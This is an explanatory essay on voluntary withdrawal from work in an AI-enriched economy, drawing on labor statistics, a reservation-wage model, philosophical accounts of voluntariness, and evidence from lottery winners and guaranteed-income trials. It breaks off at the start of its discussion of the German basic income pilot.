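# Voluntary Withdrawal from Work in an Economy Made Rich by AI

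## What is voluntary withdrawal from work, and why might AI cause it?

Voluntary withdrawal from work means leaving paid work, or cutting hours, when a person could still get acceptable work. Displacement means losing work because machines do the tasks and employers need fewer people. AI could cause either, but most writing on AI and jobs is about displacement, such as how many clerks, drivers or programmers employers will no longer need. Withdrawal is the worker's choice. If AI makes a country much richer, some people will be able to live without a wage, and if it makes the remaining jobs worse, some will turn those jobs down.

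In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, the economist Chandar expects AI to reduce the share of adults in the labor force over about fifty years by making people rich enough to live decently without a job. Chandar does not expect jobs to become impossible to find.

### What the official figures count

The US government measures work through a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, people with a job are employed, and people without one are unemployed if they have actively looked for work in the past four weeks and could start a job. Apart from people in institutions and the armed forces, everyone else aged 16 or over is "not in the labor force". The labor force participation rate is the share of the population that has a job or is looking for one. The Bureau works out people's status from their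 answers about what they did last week and in the past four weeks, rather than asking them whether they are unemployed.

A person who stops looking for work therefore leaves the unemployment count within weeks, whatever the reason. Someone who stops because they inherited a fortune is put in the same category as someone who gives up after 300 unanswered applications, and both departures lower the unemployment rate.

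This happened on a large scale in 2026. The unemployment rate fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell by 913,000, but the number with jobs also fell, by 123,000, and the participation rate dropped from 62.5 to 61.8 percent. The lower unemployment rate is compatible with two readings. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that unemployment had declined for "the wrong reason", since workers had dropped out. Rainey also quotes Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics, who called the bureau's report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want to work already have jobs.

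The Bureau does ask people outside the labor force whether they want a job. In November 2026, 5.5 million of 105.3 million said they did, or about one in twenty. Of these, 1.5 million were available for work and had looked in the past year but not in the past four weeks. They included 328,000 discouraged workers, who had stopped looking because they expected to find no job. Iowa State University's *Why aren't citizens who have given up looking for work not included* gives formulas for broader unemployment rates that count some of these people. Adding discouraged workers to both the unemployed and the labor force gives a rate of 4.2 percent for November. The widest measure also counts the rest of the 1.5 million and part-time workers who want full-time jobs, and comes to about 7.5 percent.

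Most of the other 100 million are retired, studying, ill or looking after a family, so they cannot all be counted as people who have withdrawn by choice. The survey question also does not specify a wage or a kind of work, so a person can truthfully answer "no" and still accept a good offer the next day. The discouraged group is mixed too, because it includes people who believe there are no jobs in their own line of work, even if employers in other lines are hiring.

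Figures on displacement have the same gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines long-tenured displaced workers as those who had held a job for at least three years and lost or left it because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. Machines are only one possible cause. According to the Bureau's *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), there were 3.3 million such workers between 2023 and 2025. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them had jobs again, 18.3 percent were unemployed, and 15.7 percent, or about half a million people, had left the labor force. Some of those who left were presumably glad to retire early, and others gave up looking for work.

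### A model of the choice to work

Economists treat the decision to work as a trade of free time for income. The central quantity is the reservation wage, the lowest wage at which a person would take a job. The New York Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, runs a large consumer survey that asks people the least they would accept for a job "in a line of work that you would consider". The average answer reached a record $84,762 in March 2026, according to the New York Fed's *SCE Labor Market Survey*. It had fallen to $74,236 a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Workers Open to Lower Wage Amid Perceived Decline in Labor Market*, so the series varies considerably. Respondents with jobs are naming the pay that would make them switch employers, which is different from the pay below which they would stop working.

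When people grow richer, two effects can change how much they work. The income effect is the fall in work that comes from being richer at the same wage, because a person who already has more gains less from the next dollar. The substitution effect is the rise in work that comes from each hour paying more. A pay rise has both effects, which work in opposite directions. Unearned income, such as dividends, government transfers or a lottery prize spread over time, has only the income effect. Chandar uses this distinction to explain why European aristocrats once worked less than the poor while high earners today work more. The aristocrats received rents from land whether they worked or not, whereas today's high earners give up a lot of money for each hour they take off.

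A small model makes the two forces exact. A person has one unit of time and chooses the fraction h to spend working. The wage for the whole unit is w, unearned income is y, and the person picks h to maximize

ln(wh + y) + b·ln(1 − h)

The first term is the value of income and the second the value of free time, with b setting how much free time matters. At the best choice, the income from a little more work is worth exactly as much as the free time it costs, which means w/(wh + y) = b/(1 − h). Solving for hours gives

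h = (1 − b·y/w)/(1 + b)

Hours reach zero when w falls to b·y, so b·y is the reservation wage. The table works this out for b = 1.5.

| Wage (w) | Unearned income (y) | Hours (h) | Total income (wh + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.40 | 40 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.40 | 80 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.28 | 48 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.16 | 56 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.20 | 32 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.20 | 16 |

For a person who lives on wages alone, doubling the wage does not change hours, because the two effects cancel exactly. Any unearned income reduces hours, and at a wage of 100 the person stops working when it reaches about 67. Hours fall to zero fastest when unearned income rises and the wage falls. At a wage of 100 and unearned income of 20, hours are 0.28. Doubling the unearned income reduces them to 0.16, and cutting the wage to 60 reduces them to 0.20. Doing both reduces them to zero. AI would be expected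 to have this combined effect if it raises the returns to capital while taking over tasks that people now do for pay.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, use a more general version of this model and find that a lower wage with a higher unearned income can leave a worker better or worse off, depending on which change is larger. The table includes examples of each. A person with a wage of 60 and unearned income of 40 consumes 40, as much as someone with a wage of 100 and no unearned income, but does not work at all. A person with a wage of 60 and unearned income of 20 works 0.20 and is also better off than at 100 and zero, because the extra free time outweighs the lost income. A person with a wage of 30 and unearned income of 10 also works 0.20 but is much worse off than at 100 and zero. Hours are the same in these last two cases because they depend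 only on the ratio of y to w, so data on hours alone cannot show whether a person is better off.

The model lets people cut their hours gradually. Economists call this a change on the intensive margin (how many hours people work if they work), as opposed to the extensive margin (whether they work at all). But many real jobs are only offered full-time. If the person in the model must choose between working 0.40 and not working at a wage of 100, they quit once their unearned income reaches about 35, roughly half the earlier figure. So the same gain in wealth could lead more people to leave work entirely in a country with few part-time jobs, and to work shorter weeks in a country with many.

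The size of these responses depends heavily on the logarithm in the formula. *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, from November 2026, uses a more general model in which a parameter called sigma sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At sigma = 0 there is no income effect. Sigma = 1 gives the logarithm used here, which has a stronger income effect than the paper's benchmark of sigma = 0.6. With b = 1.5, the logarithmic model implies that each extra dollar of unearned income cuts earnings by 60 cents. In the Swedish lottery evidence that the paper cites, the cut is about 10 cents. Matching that figure would require b to be about 0.11, but then a person without unearned income would work 90 percent of all available time. The simple model therefore indicates the direction of the responses but gives a poor estimate of their size.

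It also holds the wage fixed. If many people withdrew, employers would have to pay the remaining workers more, and some of those who left would come back. And it treats work only as a loss of time, but people have reasons to work besides pay, which *What is Work For?* (2026) tries to measure.

### Two routes out of work

People may leave work because they can afford to, most obviously when they have unearned income from shares or state payments. Chandar bets that fewer people would work if the government gave everyone a million dollars a year. But if it paid the million only to those who worked 40 hours a week, a lot of people would work those hours. Money acts as unearned income only when people receive it whether or not they work.

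The other way AI might lead people to work less is by making goods cheaper, but the simple model above misses this effect. If all prices halve, the wage and unearned income both double in real terms, so their ratio and hours stay the same. Korinek and Juelfs add a minimum level of consumption that a person needs to survive. With a wage of 100 and no unearned income, adding a minimum that costs 20 to the model raises hours from 0.40 to 0.52, because the person has to cover necessities first. If AI cuts the cost of those necessities to 10, hours fall to 0.46. Cheaper necessities therefore reduce hours much as a modest private income would. Korinek and Juelfs also use the minimum to distinguish people who work "out of need", because their unearned income would not keep them alive, from those who work "out of choice".

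People may also leave because the available jobs fall short of what they expected. The pay may be lower than they trained for, or the work may be duller, harder or of lower standing. In the model, disliking a job raises the reservation wage. For example, a person with unearned income of 10 has a reservation wage of 15. If the job is unpleasant enough to double the burden of the first hour of work, the reservation wage rises to 30, and the person would turn down an offer of 25 that they would otherwise have accepted.

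This second route depends partly on the first. A person with no unearned income, no savings and no one to help has a reservation wage of zero and must take whatever work there is. Refusing a bad job requires some other means of support, such as parents with a spare room, a spouse's salary or a benefit payment. An increase in family wealth can therefore lead to more refusals even if the jobs have not changed.

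### When is leaving voluntary?

Economists have argued for decades over whether voluntary unemployment really differs from involuntary unemployment. According to the encyclopedia entry *Voluntary Unemployment*, John Maynard Keynes distinguished people who refuse work at the going reward from those who have no job because demand is weak. Robert Lucas rejected this distinction, writing that "however miserable one's current work options, one can always choose to accept them", in a passage that the economist David Glasner criticizes in *Involuntary Unemployment, the Mind-Body Problem, and Rubbernecking* (2021). Andolfatto (2015) similarly argues that people don't choose a fall in demand for their labor, but they do choose whether to work at the lower wage or leave. Andolfatto asks whether calling that exit involuntary would also require us to speak of "involuntary employment" when people lose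 their private income and have to take a lousy job.

This is consistent, but it makes every exit from work voluntary, so the word no longer separates the heiress from the unwanted job-seeker. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, develops a more useful test proposed by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti. An act is non-voluntary if the person does it because they have no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard such as well-being. Colburn narrows the test, so that an alternative is unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the person. On this view the answer to Andolfatto's question is yes. Someone who takes a grim job only to avoid hunger is working non-voluntarily, and Korinek and Juelfs's "out of need" describes that person well. Bornschein (2022) argues that the account has implications Olsaretti herself would not welcome, but it still distinguishes between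 the following cases better than Lucas's remark does.

The first and plainest case of voluntary withdrawal is a programmer who retires on AI shares, as some people have. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, relays an estimate that about 5,300 employees would hold an average of $62 million each if the company were worth $2 trillion. Smith put the actual value at about 80 percent of that, or some $50 million each. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, reported that staff of Anthropic and its rival OpenAI had already cashed out US$14 billion. At a return of 3 percent, $50 million yields $1.5 million a year. By the formula above, with b = 1.5, a job taking up 0.40 of the programmer's time would have to pay at a rate of $900,000 a year before even the first hour was worth working. The withdrawal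 is voluntary because the programmer's old job is still acceptable. Colburn is explicit that an option does not become unacceptable merely because another is far better.

Real retirements can combine both routes, the means to leave and a job that has changed for the worse. *More tech workers are retiring early because they don’t want to deal* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes Jennifer Kerns, a program manager at the software company GitHub, who retired in March 2026 at the age of 60. Kerns was already planning to retire, most of her managers had left, and AI had become the company's "sole focus". She was not afraid of losing her job and thought she could learn the tools, but she said, "It offends me." If her objection is moral, philosophers disagree about whether it could make her choice non-voluntary. Colburn holds that moral objections to the alternatives do not make a choice non-voluntary, while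 Olsaretti, in a reply also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, thinks that the moral character of the options should count.

A graduate who refuses warehouse work is harder to classify. Suppose he trained as an analyst, AI now does most of what junior analysts did, and the only employer hiring nearby runs a warehouse. He lives with his parents and says he has no acceptable option. Colburn argues that a man who thinks champagne is the only acceptable drink still chooses it voluntarily, because his standard is wrong. If the warehouse pays enough to live on and is reasonably safe, the graduate has withdrawn voluntarily, however understandable his disappointment. If the work would injure him or the pay would not cover food and rent, his withdrawal is not voluntary. In both cases, displacement contributed to his withdrawal, since AI removed the job he wanted. Official statistics don't make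 this distinction. He counts as unemployed if he keeps applying for analyst jobs, as a discouraged worker if he stopped last month because there are none, and as neither if he tells the survey interviewer that he does not want a job.

The last case is a clerk who loses her job to software, looks for another for a year and then stops. She counts as unemployed while she searches, and then as a discouraged worker until twelve months after her last application. After that the Bureau still counts her among people who want a job but no longer among the discouraged, though her situation has not changed. If no employer would have hired her on acceptable terms, her exit is delayed displacement. But if she wrongly believes this, and an office across town would have hired her, then acceptable work existed, and a literal reading of the definition would put her with the programmer. Colburn's example of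 a bank manager suggests otherwise. The manager opens the safe for a robber whose gun, unknown to her, is empty, and she acts non-voluntarily because she believes that she has no choice. Olsaretti accepts this but asks whether every kind of mistaken belief should count. The clerk's surely should, because she could not have had a job that she had no realistic way of finding.

Her case changes again if her husband owns shares that have tripled in value. She might then stop looking partly because the search seems hopeless and partly because the couple no longer needs her salary. Colburn counts an act as non-voluntary only when the lack of acceptable alternatives is the sole reason for it, so her exit becomes voluntary if the money alone would have made her stop. In an economy that AI has made rich, many exits could become voluntary in this way even if the job prospects of those leaving did not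 improve.

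## How do lottery winners change the way they work?

Lottery prizes help economists measure the income effect, which is how becoming richer changes the amount people work when their wage stays the same. A prize comes as a surprise and does not change what an employer will pay the winner for an hour's work. Among players with the same number of tickets, only chance decides who wins how much, so if winners of large prizes go on to work less than winners of small ones, the money is the likely cause. Other sources of money make the effect harder to isolate. People who live partly on dividends or a spouse's salary may differ from everyone else in how much they like work. A rise in share prices usually comes with other changes in the economy, and heirs often expect an inheritance and adjust how much they work before it arrives.

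### Evidence from Massachusetts, Sweden and US tax records

Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote (2001), in *Estimating the Effect of Unearned Income on Labor Earnings, Savings, and Consumption*, surveyed people who had played the Massachusetts lottery between 1984 and 1988. The study compared 237 winners of major prizes, which the state paid out over 20 years, with 259 people who had won between $100 and $5,000. Respondents shared their Social Security earnings records for the six years before and the six years after the win. For each extra dollar of yearly prize money, winners earned about 11 cents less. That estimate leaves out the 43 biggest winners, because people who have already stopped working cannot cut back further, and including them would lower the average response per dollar. The survey's main weakness is that only 42 percent of the winners replied, and the reply rate fell as the prizes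 grew.

Swedish population registers have almost no such gaps. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) used them to follow about 201,000 people who had won prizes or held tickets in three lotteries. One lottery was run through bank accounts that paid prizes instead of interest, and half of all Swedes held such an account in the late 1980s. The others were a monthly subscription lottery and a scratch-card game. The researchers sorted players into groups within which only luck determined the size of the prize. One group was made up of 1,509 account holders who had each won exactly one fixed prize in the December 1990 draw.

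Winners' annual earnings before tax fell almost at once by about 1.1 percent of the prize and stayed lower for more than ten years. A prize of a million kronor, or about $140,000, cut earnings by about 11,000 kronor a year, or 5.5 percent of average earnings. It also cut the working week by 1.3 hours and the share of winners in work by 2 percentage points. People who left work accounted for roughly 40 percent of the drop in earnings over the first five years and 24 percent by the tenth year. Most of the rest came from shorter hours, since hourly pay barely changed. Winners were no more likely than others to switch employer or occupation.

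To extend these results over a whole life, Cesarini and colleagues fitted a model in which people retire by 65 and die at 80. It gives a lifetime marginal propensity to earn, which is the total change in a winner's after-tax earnings as a share of the prize. This runs from −0.17 for a winner aged 20 to −0.04 for one aged 60, mainly because a 60-year-old has only five working years left in which to cut back. A rough check gives a similar answer for the average winner, who was 48.6 years old and had 16.4 years until 65. After-tax earnings fell by 0.576 kronor a year for every 100 kronor won, which adds up to 9.4 kronor over 16.4 years.

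The largest US study, *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023), finds a much stronger response. It uses tax records for 90,731 people aged 21 to 64 who had won at least $30,000 between 1999 and 2016. US tax records do not show how many tickets people bought, so the researchers compared each year's winners with people who won in later years. The two groups' earnings moved together until the first group won. After that, winners earned about $3,800 a year less, a fall of 11 percent. The result barely changed when the researchers compared winners with people who did not win at all. For every $100 of after-tax winnings, household earnings fell by $2.34 a year. For every $100,000, the chance that the winner had a job fell by 3.7 percentage points.

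Households in the top quarter of incomes earned $3.13 less a year for every $100 won, compared with $1.33 less in the bottom quarter. But poorer winners were more likely to stop working altogether. An extra $100,000 reduced employment by 5.2 percentage points in the bottom quarter and 2.3 points in the top quarter. The reservation wage model predicts this pattern. The same unearned income raises everyone's reservation wage, which is more likely to rise above a person's actual pay if that pay is low.

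Some winners who stayed in work also moved to jobs that paid less. An extra $10,000 a year of unearned income raised the chance of moving to a lower-paying employer by about 2 percentage points, and lowered the chance of moving to a higher-paying one by the same amount. Golosov and colleagues think these winners accepted lower pay in exchange for better conditions. If so, part of the fall in earnings came from people who still worked full-time but had become choosier about where they worked.

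### Turning a prize into a yearly income

A fall of $2.34 a year per $100 may look small, but a winner who wants the money to last can only spend a few dollars of each $100 in any one year. To compare a prize with a wage, economists convert it into an annuity, the constant yearly sum that would use it up exactly by the end of life. For a prize L won at age k, with a return r and life until age T, the yearly sum is

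y = L · [r/(1 + r)] / [1 − (1 + r)^−(T − k + 1)]

Golosov and colleagues set r at 2.5 percent, about the average real interest rate in their period, and T at 80. For someone who wins at 44, a little younger than their average winner, a $100,000 prize is spread over 37 yearly payments of 100,000 × 0.0244/0.599, or about $4,070. If the household then earns $2,300 a year less, its lost pay equals a little over half of its new income. Using each winner's actual age, the researchers estimate a marginal propensity to earn of −0.52, which means that pay falls by 52 cents for each dollar of yearly income from the prize. Tax would have taken 11 of those 52 cents, so the household can still spend 58 cents more.

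How much yearly income a prize is worth depends heavily on the winner's age. The same $100,000 is worth about $3,260 a year to a 25-year-old and $7,100 a year to a 64-year-old. A dollar of prize money should therefore reduce earnings more for an older winner, even if older and younger winners respond in the same way to a dollar of yearly income. In the US data, older winners' earnings do fall more per dollar won, while the fall per dollar of yearly income is about the same for winners aged 30 to 46 and those aged 47 to 64.

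All of this assumes that winners spread the money over their lives instead of spending it in a few years. Golosov and colleagues tested this by estimating winners' wealth from the interest and dividends on their tax returns. By that method, unearned income rose by an average of $8,265 a year, close to the $7,497 that the annuity formula gives. In Sweden, some scratch-card winners received a lump sum and others a monthly payment for 10 to 50 years, and both groups cut their earnings by similar amounts.

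The simple model of hours fits the US estimate better than the Swedish one. If we ignore taxes, b, the weight on free time, must be about 1.1 to produce a fall of 52 cents. A person without unearned income would then work 48 percent of all available time, which is more believable than the 90 percent needed to match the Swedish evidence.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The headline figures are −0.52 for the United States as a whole, −0.14 for Sweden and −0.11 for Massachusetts. Golosov and colleagues recalculated their own result step by step using the earlier papers' definitions, and showed that much of the difference comes from what each study counted.

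| What the estimate counts | US tax records | Earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Household earnings, prize after tax, 2.5% return | −0.52 | −0.33 (Sweden) |
| Winner's earnings only, prize after tax, 2.5% return | −0.43 | −0.27 (Sweden) |
| Winner's earnings only, prize after tax, 1.5% return | −0.49 | −0.28 (Sweden) |
| Winner's earnings after tax, prize after tax, 1.5% return | −0.41 | −0.14 (Sweden) |
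| Household earnings, prize before tax, 2.5% return | −0.33 | – |
| Winner's earnings only, prize before tax, 2.5% return | −0.24 | – |
| Winner's earnings only, prize before tax, 10% return | −0.13 | −0.11 (Massachusetts) |

According to Golosov and colleagues, earlier American work overstated the gain in wealth and understated the fall in earnings. Imbens, Rubin and Sacerdote measured prizes before tax, but the US taxes winnings as ordinary income, so winners had much less to spend. They also left out spouses' earnings and assumed a return of 10 percent, at which $100,000 won at age 44 would count as about $9,370 a year instead of $4,070. When the same three choices are applied to the tax records, the result is almost the same as in the Massachusetts survey. A 2021 study of American parents by Bulman, Fairlie, Goodman and Isen also gives a similar result once the definitions are the same,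 with earnings falling by $1.17 per $100 of pre-tax winnings, compared with $1.29.

The Swedish estimate depends most on whether earnings are counted before or after tax. A Swede who earns 100 kronor less loses far less than that in take-home pay, so the after-tax response is half the size of the pre-tax one. The after-tax figure shows how much spending money people give up for free time, while the pre-tax figure is closer to what the economy and the treasury lose when people work less.

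Even on the same definitions, American households give up $2.34 a year per $100 won, compared with $1.31 for Swedish households. Prize size may explain part of this gap, because the Swedish estimate rests mostly on comparisons with people who won large sums, and in both countries the response per dollar seems to shrink as the prize grows. But leaving out the largest prizes raises the Swedish estimate by only 10 to 30 percent, and it would have to rise by nearly 80 percent to match the American one. There is probably also a real difference between the two countries, in taxes, benefits or working hours, which the lottery data alone cannot identify. Golosov and colleagues warn economists against using one country's figure in a model of another, as several have done to justify treating income effects as negligible.

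### Most winners keep working

Surveys, however, seem to show that most winners keep working. Chan, Bales and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, report in their review *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* that 85 to 89 percent of winners in US and Swedish studies carried on working. They take this as a sign of how much people value work apart from the pay. For one of those studies, *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, Arvey, Harpaz and Liao (2004) wrote to winners in Ohio and Iowa. Of the 117 people in their final sample, 100 still worked and 17 had stopped.

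A response of 50 cents per dollar is compatible with nearly all workers keeping a job, because most prizes are too small to live on. In the US tax records, the median winner gained about $44,000 after tax, or $1,900 a year. The average was much higher because a few people won a great deal. Earnings fell by $3,800 on average, or about $2.29 per $100 won, which implies an average prize of roughly $165,000. Employment falls by 3.7 points per $100,000 won, so a prize of that size would reduce it by about 6 points. Since 79 percent of winners had jobs before they won, about one worker in thirteen would stop working.

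The survey in Ohio and Iowa involved far more money. The average prize was $3.63 million in 1999 dollars, and those who kept working had won $2.59 million on average. These two figures imply that the 17 who stopped had won an average of nearly $10 million. Arvey and colleagues cite a 1978 study in which Kaplan found that nearly 80 percent of million-dollar winners had quit, compared with about 25 percent of those who won $50,000. A later survey by Kaplan found that only 11 percent of winners had quit, so the results vary a lot between samples.

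Earnings records are more reliable than questionnaire replies, and the Massachusetts study has them for its 43 biggest winners, who received an average of $160,000 a year in 1986 dollars. Seventy percent of them had earnings in the year before they won, 49 percent a year after the win, and 33 percent six years after. Over the same seven years, the share fell from 69 to 57 percent among people with tiny prizes, probably in large part because they were reaching retirement age. It fell only slightly faster among the other major winners, from about 75 to 60 percent. If the biggest winners had followed the same path as people with tiny prizes, 58 percent would still have had earnings. That would mean the money led about four in ten of those people to stop working. The true share could be much higher or lower, because the group had only 43 people and winners of larger prizes were less likely to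 reply to the survey.

This is close to what people predict about themselves. In an August 2013 Gallup poll, 31 percent of American workers said they would stop working if they won $10 million. In three earlier polls, between 39 and 44 percent said so.

Larger prizes reduce earnings more in total but less per dollar. Golosov and colleagues found that winners of $30,000 to $300,000 cut their earnings by more than $5.50 a year for each $100 won, while winners of over $1 million cut theirs by less than $1. The effect on employment per dollar shrinks in the same way, since nobody's earnings can fall below zero. The figure for smaller prizes is puzzling because, by the annuity formula, $100 provides only about $4 a year, so these winners gave up more pay than the prize would replace. They may have spent the money over a few years instead of a lifetime, for example on a long break from work. Something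 other than the prize may also affect people's earnings around the time they win. In either case, the average of 52 cents combines very different responses, and it would be a mistake to apply it to someone with a fortune.

Many winners who keep working also work less. Only 63 percent of the winners in Ohio and Iowa had stayed full-time with the same employer. About 14 percent had gone part-time, 10 percent had started a business and 6 percent had stopped for a while and then returned. A survey that records only whether the winner has a job misses most of these changes, as well as any change in the spouse's hours. Among married couples in Sweden, spouses cut their earnings by about half as much as the winners did. *Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery*, which uses data from the Dutch State Lottery, found that winners worked fewer hours but were not very likely to leave the labor force,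 and that the effect appeared mainly among young single people without children.

Age also matters, because people close to retirement give up work more readily. The winners in Ohio and Iowa were 43 on average when they won, and the researchers left out anyone who had already retired. Among Americans who won between the ages of 62 and 64, an extra $100,000 raised the chance of leaving work for at least a year by 5 percentage points, from a baseline of 43 percent. If AI wealth mostly led people in their early sixties to retire sooner, the participation rate would fall even though few younger people had stopped working.

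Only 16 percent of the winners who received the questionnaire in Ohio and Iowa returned it. Arvey and colleagues found almost no differences between those who replied early and those who replied late, and the 49 respondents they identified had won about as much as everyone else. But nobody knows how many of those who never replied were still working, and people who are proud of having kept their jobs may well be more willing to answer a survey about work. The 85 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence than the tax and population registers, although the arithmetic above suggests that it is about right, or even low, for ordinary prizes.

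### From one winner to a whole economy

A lottery winner gets rich alone, without changing the wages employers offer, so a study of winners can isolate the effect of unearned income. The main reason for caution in applying this evidence to AI is that AI could enrich millions of people at once and change their wages at the same time. In the simple model with b = 1.1 and a wage of 100, a person without unearned income works 0.48 of the available time, and an unearned income of 20 reduces this to 0.37. A lottery study measures this drop. If so many people cut back that employers had to raise the wage to 120, hours would recover slightly to 0.39. If AI instead pushed the wage down to 60, hours would fall to 0.30. The lottery evidence could therefore overstate or understate the response to AI, depending on whether wages rose or fell.

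Winners also live among people who still have jobs. Someone who quits at 45 may have nobody to spend weekdays with and may feel judged for not working. Both problems would ease if half their neighbours had quit too. Chan and colleagues expect norms about work to shift if working patterns change on a large scale, but to persist in the short term or where only some people lose their jobs. If so, withdrawal might start near the level the lottery studies suggest and then grow. Competition for scarce goods would reduce withdrawal. A lone winner can outbid others for a house near the beach, but if everyone is richer, its price goes up, and some people will keep working to afford it.

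The effect on work also depends on who receives the money. US lottery winners come from all parts of the income scale, whereas AI profits would go first to shareholders. If shareholders are mostly well-paid people, the lottery results suggest that earnings would fall a lot but relatively few people would stop working. Equal payments to everyone would lead more low-paid workers to leave. Proposals for a universal basic income in the US range from $500 to $1,000 a month, similar to the yearly value of an average prize. For a 44-year-old, $1,000 a month for life is worth about as much as a $295,000 prize. If employment falls by 3.7 percentage points per $100,000, that income would reduce it by about 11 points, before any change in wages and without counting the taxes needed to pay for it. The guaranteed-income trial in Texas and Illinois tested similar payments directly.

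Lottery wins are also unexpected, whereas people could see AI wealth coming years ahead. Golosov and colleagues point out that people who expect to become richer adjust before the money arrives. The average American winner was in their forties and already had a trade, colleagues and habits, but a teenager who expected to live on dividends or a state payment might never train for a job. Lottery studies cannot measure this effect of expecting wealth, and over several decades it could matter more than the response they do measure.

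## Do people given regular cash work less?

A guaranteed income is a regular cash payment with no work requirement. If everyone gets it, it is called a universal basic income. It resembles what a government might pay its citizens out of AI profits more closely than a lottery prize does. Recipients keep the payment however much they earn, so it has only an income effect, and theory predicts that they will work somewhat less. Supporters argue that the cash could help people into work by paying for childcare or transport, or by letting them hold out for a better job.

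American cities and charities have tested regular cash payments many times. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count 122 US pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid a total of $481 million to about 41,000 people. Only 30 of the pilots both assigned the money at random and published results on employment.

### The trial in Texas and Illinois

The most detailed results come from a trial by the research group OpenResearch, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) describes how two non-profits enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in and around Dallas and Chicago, mostly by sending letters that offered "$50 or more" a month. Participants' household incomes were at most three times the federal poverty line and averaged about $29,900. Everyone received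 $50 a month at first. In late 2020 the researchers chose 1,000 participants at random to get $1,000 a month for three years, which raised the average household's income by about 40 percent. The other 2,000 stayed on $50 a month, which gave them a reason to keep answering questions. Of all participants, 96 percent completed the last main survey.

The January 2026 revision of the paper estimates that employment fell by 4.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. The 2024 version, whose figures still circulate, put the fall at about 2 points. The revised estimate combines survey answers, which alone give a fall of 2.3 points, with the records that employers file for state unemployment insurance, which alone give 6.6. The records miss gig workers and some contractors, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into that kind of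 work. In the control group, 63 percent had a job on the combined measure, so roughly one in fifteen recipients who would otherwise have worked did not.

Vivalt and colleagues measured whether people had a job, though they call the 4.1-point fall a drop in labor market participation. The official participation rate also counts people looking for work, and recipients were somewhat more likely than the control group to be looking, so that rate would probably have fallen by less.

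Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group, counting people without jobs as working zero hours. Most of the drop came from people leaving their main job or not taking one, and little came from people giving up a second job. Many low-paid jobs don't let workers choose their hours. At the start of the trial, 44 percent of those in work said they would prefer more or fewer hours.

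Recipients' partners also worked less. Together, a recipient and any partner worked 2.5 fewer hours a week, and partners accounted for nearly half of that fall. Only about a third of participants lived with a partner at the start, which implies that those partners worked three or four fewer hours a week on average. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the result is not statistically significant once they correct for the number of outcomes they tested. If the result is right, a study that follows only recipients will miss much of the effect.

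Household income apart from the payments fell by about $3,200 a year, or 28 cents for each extra dollar received. The fall in the recipient's own income accounted for 16 of those 28 cents. Participants' reports of total household income implied a fall of $4,300, but they seemed to overstate the fall in their individual income, so the researchers scaled the household figure down by the same proportion to get $3,200.

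All of these figures are differences from the control group, not declines from before the trial. About 58 percent of each group had a job when they enrolled, which for many was during the first months of the pandemic. While the payments were running, about 72 percent of recipients told interviewers they had a job, compared with 74 percent of the control group. Employment rose in both groups as the economy recovered, but it rose slightly less among recipients than it would have without the payments.

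The gap between the groups grew during the second and third years. It seemed to narrow towards the end, as recipients looked harder for work before the payments stopped. After the payments ended, employer records still showed recipients behind, but the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

### What the recipients did with the time

Participants used a phone app to record a whole day in 15-minute steps. These diaries show that work fell by about 1.4 hours a week, close to the survey figure. Leisure took up the largest share of the freed time, followed by travel other than commuting. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job search or self-improvement.

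The money did not lead to better jobs. The researchers asked employed participants about 35 aspects of their work, including pay, benefits, training, stability and how their boss treated them. Recipients earned 13 cents an hour less than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients were more likely to have applied for a job recently but sent fewer applications, and their spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's average of 7.8 months. One would expect this if the cash had raised the lowest wage they would accept.

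Recipients also became more interested in starting a business, but they did not clearly start more businesses. Those in their twenties cut back on work more than those in their thirties. Some of the younger recipients may have been studying, but their increase in education was too small to distinguish from chance. Reports of a disability or health problem that limited work rose by 4 percentage points, though the difference was no longer significant by the last survey. Vivalt and colleagues suggest that recipients may have seen doctors more and received more diagnoses, or that people without jobs may have become more inclined to think of themselves as disabled.

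Recipients were more satisfied with their lives in the first year. The gain had shrunk by the second year and was gone by the third, even though the payments continued and recipients' extra free time had increased. A one-year trial would have shown that the money made people happier and missed most of its effect on work.

Before the results came out, the researchers asked other economists to predict them. Economists affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research predicted the effects on employment and hours fairly accurately but expected larger gains in wages and education than the trial produced.

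### Trials that found less, or nothing

The German basic income pilot was similar to the American one in length and in the age of its recipients. More than two million people applied, and a charity paid the winners €1,200 a month from June 2021. In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 similar people who did not get the money. All of them lived alone, and few were out of work at the start. Employment was 0.3 percentage points lower among recipients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

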